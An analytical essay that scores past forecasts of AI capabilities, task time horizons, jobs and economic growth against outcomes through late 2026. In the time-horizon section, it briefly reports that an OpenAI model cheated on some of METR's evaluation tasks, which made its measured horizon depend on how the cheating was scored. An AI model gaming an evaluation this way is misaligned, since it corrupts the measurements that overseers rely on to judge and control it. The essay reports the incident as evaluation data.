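Forecasts can switch from too early to too late even if people always predict that an ability is the same number of years away. Suppose they always say ten years, and the ability arrives in 2022. A forecast from 1992 predicts 2002 and has a timing error of +20 years, one from 2012 is exactly right, and one from 2021 predicts 2031 and has an error of −9 years. Something like this seems to have happened with AI forecasts.

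### Surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. In 2023 Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded their median dates and found that six milestones had come early and six were late or overdue, so the researchers showed no consistent bias.

This balance is partly luck. Fifteen of the 32 milestones, including all six early ones, had the same forecast date, 2026. That ten-year horizon looks more like a round guess than a calculation. The result also depends on including the overdue milestones. Among the 11 milestones that AI had reached, the median timing error was −4 years, but this leaves out laundry and the video game Angry Birds, at which AI was forecast to beat the best humans by 2020.

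Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers did much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. That count alone proves little, because the earliest median date was 2024 and any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early. Better evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If they had judged their uncertainty well, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

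Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. For instance, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed, achieved another five, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Grading is also partly a matter of judgement here. Alexander counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey, but not when he scores the 2022 one. The stricter grading would leave only four early milestones in the 2016 survey.

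In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Alexander points out that this is halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. Moving all the dates earlier by the same amount would correct the average but leave the order wrong.

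The wording of a question could shift researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2016 Grace asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, the median answer was 2138. Whatever the true date, the timing errors of the two answers will differ by 77 years.

The largest errors so far were about mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they brought this forward to 2037. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such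 as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026, so the timing error was about −28 years on a 30-year forecast horizon.

### Superforecasters and company leaders

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months they discussed catastrophic risks and related technologies in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. The participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

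Superforecasters and experts in the XPT forecast when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median as 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. At the time, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected comparable systems between 2028 and 2040.

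The superforecasters' views on long-range questions weren't very firm. In a follow-up survey, about 26% gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is almost the same period. Hadshar also notes little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

The institute scored the first questions to come due in 2025. The superforecasters had expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the AI experts had expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten years before that of the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting record.

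Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, found the same order when he compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only company leaders expected too much, and they did so only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

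He also scored his own forecasts for LEAP, the expert panel. The table sets some of these beside the older ones.

| Forecast | Date expected | Date reached | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | +30 years |
| Researchers, 2016: publishable theorems | 2066 | 2026 at the latest | −40 years or earlier |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | −10 years |
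| Researchers, 2024: famous unsolved problem | 2054 | September 2026 | −28 years |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths test | End of 2026 | End of 2025 at the latest | −1 year or earlier |
| Todd, 2025: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | End of 2026 | End of 2025 at the latest | −1 year or earlier |
| Most forecasters: three-hour task time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | April 2026 | −8 months |

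No single correction factor fits these errors. Solving the unsolved problem took about 6% of the time the researchers expected, and the FrontierMath score Todd predicted took at most about a quarter of the time he expected. The developments that the company leaders predicted within six months took one to three times that long. Anyone correcting a new forecast would need to know which kind of forecaster made it.

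Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and his rule for company leaders is based on his impression rather than a scored sample. The misses also share a cause, so they aren't independent evidence. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old and new rates, but the faster one continued.

He says he corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Shortening his newer forecasts because the older ones were too slow would correct the same mistake twice.

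A few people expected the progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a Millennium-type result only a 7% chance by December 2027.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

The most ambitious dated forecast by an AI company can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would have intellectual abilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an earlier essay that it could work alone for weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

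Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this description testable. By its criteria, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. The forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025, the author gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

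As of December 2026 the forecast is still open, but public AI models don't meet its description. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

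Anthropic's internal models may be better. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when AI capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can't check much of that assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

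Doubling the pace of progress is a long way from automating research. To see what Anthropic's date would require, Redwood Research sketched a path on which AI makes research engineers five times faster by September 2026 and replaces them by December. The author expected that AI would make them only about twice as fast by early 2027. That would less than double the pace of research, because experiments still take time and computing power. If METR's estimate of a twofold pace is right, progress at Anthropic is ahead of the author's sceptical forecast but behind the company's.

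An earlier forecast by Amodei shows why the choice of measure matters. He expected AI to start writing 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened, and that it wouldn't have meant much if it had. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff put into use, but the staff said it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

It would be a mistake to correct Anthropic's date with Todd's rule for six-month claims. The rule is based only on claims with a six-month horizon, so there is no way to tell from them whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. Events forecast to take six months took six to 18, which is one to three times as long, but also up to a year late. Multiplying the two years from March 2025 by one to three gives a date between March 2027 and March 2031, while adding up to a year gives a date between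 March 2027 and March 2028.

### Measuring the task time horizon

Forecasts of the task time horizon are easier to score, because METR has measured it repeatedly. METR's staff pay skilled programmers to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then run each AI model six times on every task and fit a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

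ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time a person needs. A better model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the task time horizon is 2^(α/β).

A model's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works on them. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

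Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means that two forecasts with the same magnitude error in hours may have misjudged AI's abilities by very different amounts.

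### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because she thought growth might have sped up.

METR's February estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came six months earlier than a forecast path starting in mid-January would put it. If the path instead starts in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 (with a time horizon of five hours), the estimate came five months early. The magnitude error also falls from +0.78 to +0.59, because the path with the earlier start had already reached 6.6 hours by February.

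METR's wide confidence interval matters far more than the starting date. On the November path, the lower end (5.3 hours) would put AI about two months behind her forecast, and the upper end (66 hours) about 19 months ahead. To narrow this range, METR had only 19 tasks that took people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably.

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but decided her forecast had been much too low. In March she guessed that by the end of the year AI would have a horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

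Later measurements were even harder to interpret. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks, so the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

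| Treatment of runs with cheating | Task time horizon | Position on Cotra's January path |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | On schedule |
| Left out | 71 hours | 15 months ahead |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | More than two years ahead |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. All three come from the same model and the same tasks, yet Cotra's forecast could look excellent or far too low depending on which one is used.

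In November METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, AI was still five to six months ahead of Cotra's January path, roughly as in February, but well short of the 100 hours she had guessed in March. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months, so her revision may turn out to be further from the truth than her original median. The comparison is uncertain because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but it shows how easily a forecaster can overcorrect after one noisy measurement.

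The estimates of how long tasks take people add more uncertainty. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people who had attempted a task and failed, the time horizons rose by 28 to 47%, or one or two months of progress at the current doubling time.

Not everyone who expected a departure from the trend underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon little more than a quarter as long. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but not fast enough to reach eight hours by August. Greenblatt took this possibility seriously, but it wasn't his median forecast, so it doesn't count as a miss in the same way as Cotra's.

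### How one growth rate moved a date by decades

In 2020 Cotra published a much longer-range forecast, known as the biological anchors model, or bio anchors. It gave a median date in the early 2050s for AI that could transform the world. The model compares the amount of computation needed to train such an AI with the amount available to the largest developers.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it by weighting and combining biological anchors. One was the computation in a human brain. The highest was 10⁴⁵ operations, a guess at all the computation that animal brains had performed during evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations.

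The second quantity was effective compute, meaning the number of operations a developer can afford, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them. If it grows by a steady factor each year, then

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes John Crox's comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's Bio Anchors model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. Her main error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, when it improved by 200%.

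Suppose the gap is a factor of 10¹², starting in 2020. The table shows how the date depends on growth in effective compute.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Actual algorithmic progress, her other rates | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| All actual rates | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Almost all of the change comes from algorithms. By contrast, a tenfold error in the compute needed moves the date by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate and about one year at the actual rate. People argued a lot about whether evolution or a nematode's brain was a sensible anchor, but those choices mattered far less.

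Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. Even without her downward adjustment, the date in the example would have moved only from 2042 to 2038.

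The model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, objected that it used single values instead of ranges for key growth rates. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates.

In *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph also points out that Cotra estimated how far AI fell short of the brain partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI. She estimated the gap at a factor of about 300, which corresponds to between four and five years at her growth rate.

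The timing error in the date can't be measured yet, because the AI it refers to hasn't arrived. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gave a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 with the newer data, but that 13-year difference is only between two forecasts. The error in effective compute can be measured. After five years, effective compute was (10.7/3.6)⁵, or about 230, times the level Cotra's rates implied, a magnitude error of +5.4.

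### Timing errors, magnitude errors and the choice of tests

For most of these forecasts, an auditor gains nothing by measuring both timing and magnitude errors. A forecast of when AI will solve a famous problem, such as winning at Go, can have only a timing error. In forecasts of effective compute and task time horizons, both errors come from a wrong growth rate, so correcting the rate removes both.

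Test scores are different because they can't exceed 100%. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. That is 2.9 times his forecast, a magnitude error of +1.08. The error is much larger if the auditor counts unsolved problems instead, because his forecast implied that 68% would remain unsolved and only 6% did, about one-eleventh as many.

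He forecast a score of 97% for 2030. AI came close to that more than three years early, but its 2030 score can be at most 3 percentage points above his forecast. An auditor who looked only at scores on distant dates would conclude that he had been nearly right. When AI will soon reach a test's maximum score, only the timing error shows how badly the forecaster misjudged progress.

People also misread scores near the bottom of a test. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise two points in one year and expects two more the next will forecast too little progress, as people do with other kinds of compound growth.

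The choice of tests probably exaggerates how much forecasts underestimate AI progress. Most of the recent misses concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers have trained AI intensively by rewarding correct answers. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, and that METR found AI weaker on tasks that require judgement. In Grace's surveys, the overdue milestones included folding laundry and answering a bank's telephone calls.

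Forecasters would have looked less cautious if more of the questions had been about housework and fewer about proving theorems. The recent record supports earlier dates for capabilities that a computer can grade, at least for forecasters who haven't already allowed for the faster trend. It gives much less reason to move the dates for other capabilities, and AI already does much better on tests than in real work.

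## The record of forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy

AI has solved mathematics problems decades earlier than researchers expected, but several well-known predictions about jobs have missed their dates. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. But the United States still has a shortage of radiologists, even though their number grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger.

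### Late or wrong

Hinton combined a claim about capability with advice that makes sense only if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. The site graded the effect on jobs and marked the forecast as missed. The forecast's timing error is at least five years and still growing, but "late" may be the wrong description because the number of radiologists has moved away from the forecast, as the cost of nuclear power did. A later date would be a sensible correction only if demand for radiologists began to fall.

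The site also marks as missed Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. By October 2026 they had clearly joined it at Altman's own company, OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If one workplace is enough to fulfil the prediction, it came true at most ten months late. If agents have to be common throughout the economy, an auditor would need to decide how common before judging the prediction.

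Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 also did not come true on time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that many companies and teams have since more or less reached 100%. For them, the forecast came true at most about a year late.

Many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, software output would increase enormously and engineers would become obsolete. Narayanan reports that teams release software moderately faster and still need engineers, and that it is unclear whether users are better off. Adding a year to Amodei's date would have corrected the forecast about code but not the expectation about engineers' jobs.

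By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts. Only one had come true, a capability forecast that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were about use or jobs, and the fourth was Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and relies on two AI models to check its verdicts, so its 20% success rate is not a good guide to ordinary forecasts.

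### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Grading every claim in one long forecast is a less selective test. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes the following five years in detail. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checks its claims and finds that the technical ones held up while most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Kokotajlo concedes several of the same misses in an interview reviewing the scenario.

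He correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, then agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to take about 5×10²⁵ operations, which was about right. He expected a big surge in AI propaganda, but it was smaller than he had feared. He also expected the internet to split into ideological camps with their own software, such as a Christian one, but it didn't. He now thinks he was probably just wrong that AI persuasion would change people's political views.

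The division between technical and other claims isn't perfect, because Kokotajlo was right about some effects. He correctly predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recoup training runs costing over $100 million, and he was right to call 2026 the age of the AI assistant. His mistakes were about how AI would change politics and culture, where he mostly expected too much too soon. He gave few numbers for these changes, so nobody can calculate how far off he was.

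Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing power but have no such trend for politics. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, has a similar record so far. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track. But the scenario also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

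| Prediction | Expected | Outcome by late 2026 | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI replaces radiologists | 2021 | More radiologists than before | At least +5 years |
| Kokotajlo: revenue repays a $100 million training run | 2023 | Happened | About zero |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 2025 | Heavy use at OpenAI | At most +10 months there |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Nearly 100% in many teams | About +1 year at most for those teams |
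| *AI 2027*: China centralises its AI laboratories | Mid-2026 | Not happened | At least +5 months |

### Benchmarks and real research tasks

A forecaster who correctly predicts AI's test scores can still be wrong about its effects on work. The writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference between the two in November 2026, using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI.

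Naam converted each model's score on ECI, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, into a task time horizon of the kind METR measures, at an 80% success rate. He then compared this with the length of task that the companies' agents complete 80% of the time in real research work. The benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long.

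In another comparison, he estimated that the most capable models on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap depends heavily on which models he compares.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's current doubling time of about 3.6 months, real work would be 18 months behind the benchmarks, and at the older one of 207 days it would be almost three years behind.

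| Comparison at 80% success | Ratio | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same models, OpenAI's work | 33 | 5.0 | 18 months | 34 months |
| Same models, Google's work | 41 | 5.4 | 19 months | 36 months |
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's work | 111 | 6.8 | 24 months | 46 months |
| Most capable models, OpenAI's work | 133 | 7.1 | 25 months | 48 months |

These delays are right only if AI improves as fast at real work as it does on benchmarks. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

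OpenAI's own figures partly support him. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were better at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had been at two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months.

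If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting METR's success curve to these figures gives rough estimates of task length at other success rates. The length of task that agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. The length they complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of 19 months. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far outside the data, but they are close to Naam's 12 minutes and fit his claim that the gap is widening.

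So the same 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, could mean very different delays. If agents' performance on real work at an 80% success rate improves that slowly, closing the gap would take about eight years instead of 18 months. At a 50% success rate, the pace is much closer to that of the benchmarks. A company that can check an agent's work and try again may therefore benefit years before one that needs the agent to be right the first time.

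OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, which is a serious weakness in its data. If they gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates understate progress, but if they learned which tasks suit agents, the rates overstate it. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

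### Objections to the comparison

Naam replies to three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. The conversion from ECI adds uncertainty, because 26.7 hours at 80% success is longer than METR's original tests could reliably measure even at 50% success.

Another objection is that some real tasks may be impossible, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. If 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. If 25% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. METR excludes such tasks from its tests as far as it can, so they would lower the internal horizon but not the benchmark one. They would affect a comparison at 50% success much less.

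The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

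Differences in how well people knew the tasks could also explain part of the gap. METR's task lengths mostly reflect people who are new to the task, and the contractors who fixed METR's software took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code well, one of its 12-minute tasks might take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 2- to 7-fold, or roughly one to three doublings. This explanation is uncertain because EconoTimes reports only that OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated human effort.

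Still, other evidence suggests that part of the gap is real. METR (2026) acknowledges that the tasks in its main test suite are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Its newer tests include more judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benchmarks built from tidy, checkable tasks are unlikely to predict correctly when AI will do messier work.

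### From finished tasks to results

The fact that AI agents can complete tasks doesn't by itself show that they affect research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much agent work produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power, so nobody can tell how much the agents contributed.

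OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large effect, but the question was hypothetical, and the researchers might not act as they answered. The effect is also far short of the Automated Coder milestone, at which a company would rather give up all its human engineers than its agents.

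Narayanan gives a reason to expect such gaps to persist. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. The work between tasks is essential but hard to describe, so people still have to do it, and they limit the pace of the whole process. He predicts that even full automation of tasks in most office jobs won't cause a sudden change. If he is right, forecasts based on automated tasks will be too high even after every task has been automated, and allowing more years won't correct them.

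### How large the economic effect will be

Forecasters disagree far more about AI's effect on the whole economy. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes them as split between economists, who almost all expect less than 3 percentage points a year, and people close to the AI industry, who expect much more, up to 30.

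Daron Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, and that employers could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He puts the saving at 27% of the labour cost of each automated task. After adjusting for labour's share of total costs, he forecasts that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) will rise by at most 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

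Changing one of these numbers can't produce explosive growth. If employers automated every task that AI could affect, productivity would rise by about 3% over the decade. By the same arithmetic, even automating every task in the economy would raise productivity by only about 15%, because the method counts just the savings on existing work.

In the GATE model, built by the research group Epoch AI, AI takes over tasks, the extra output pays for more computing power, and the new computing power automates more tasks. With the default settings, the world economy is growing 30% a year by 2035. Growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, though in another version of the model it is 12% when AI has automated 40%. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches 18% a year if AI can do everything within 20 years, because machines replace scarce labour.

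Between these extremes, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive. Such work is about 60% of the economy, so output would rise by 18% over ten years. They added one percentage point to yearly growth because the same workers would innovate faster. The 18% is a one-time gain, but the extra point compounds and has added more in total after about 17 years. Economists who agree about the next decade can therefore disagree widely about the decade after it.

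| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | American productivity over ten years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | A one-time gain plus faster innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Growth if AI can do everything within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | World growth by 2035 with default settings |

Some of these figures aren't predictions. Korinek and Suh describe what would follow if AI reached a certain level, without saying that it will do so on time. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and says his timeline for such growth is longer. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Much of that gap depends on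 GATE's figure, which Erdil doesn't endorse as a prediction.

The low forecasts are also not independent. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank adapted Acemoglu's method. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that forecasts 0.15 points a year, used the same 23% figure for profitable automation. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from earlier forecasts, including one by Goldman Sachs. If the shared assumptions are wrong, many of these forecasts will miss in the same direction, as the solar models did.

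### Why neither side persuades the other

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to bring the two sides together. Its 2022 tournament asked participants for the probability that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median was initially 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. Participants earned rewards for predicting the other group's answers, but the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% while the experts' stayed at 25%, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

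The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI each spend 20 to 80 hours over two months studying the other side's arguments. They had to summarise those arguments to their opponents' satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge.

A sceptic about explosive growth, writing in Asterisk, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. For example, a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti produces growth above 20% under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so someone who doubts explosive growth can accept the model without changing their mind. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI, so a few hours of argument can't outweigh them.

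The two sides disagree much less about the near future. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%. Economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, in which case they would expect much faster growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. The large disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after 2030 or if AI improves faster than most people expect.

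### What can be scored in 2026

Nobody can settle the dispute with productivity figures from 2026. Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI will have raised productivity by about 0.2% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. The highest estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 1.3 percentage points a year from 2024, implies about 4% over the same period. A recession or a change in who has a job can move productivity by a few per cent over three years, and nobody can observe what productivity would have been without AI.

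Some forecasts also have no fixed starting date. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years after businesses have widely adopted it. Its economists note that productivity booms from past technologies began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. If productivity disappoints in 2026, they can reasonably reply that the ten years haven't started. A weak 2026 wouldn't count against Penn Wharton's forecast either, because it expects AI's contribution to peak in 2032, at 0.2 points.

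Adoption is easier to observe, but whether a forecast of it has come true depends on whether it counts firms or workers. European Central Bank researchers found that 75% of large firms in the euro area used AI, while fewer than 25% of employees used it regularly. A forecast that half of firms would use AI could therefore have come true years before the same forecast about workers. Penn Wharton assumes that 40 to 50% of workers will use AI by the end of its first decade, which is specific enough to check once that decade ends.

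Penn Wharton found in September 2025 that employment in occupations that AI could perform entirely had fallen by 0.75% since 2021. That is evidence against rapid job losses up to then. It doesn't refute Goldman's estimate that AI could replace 7% of American workers, because the estimate has no date and covers other occupations too.

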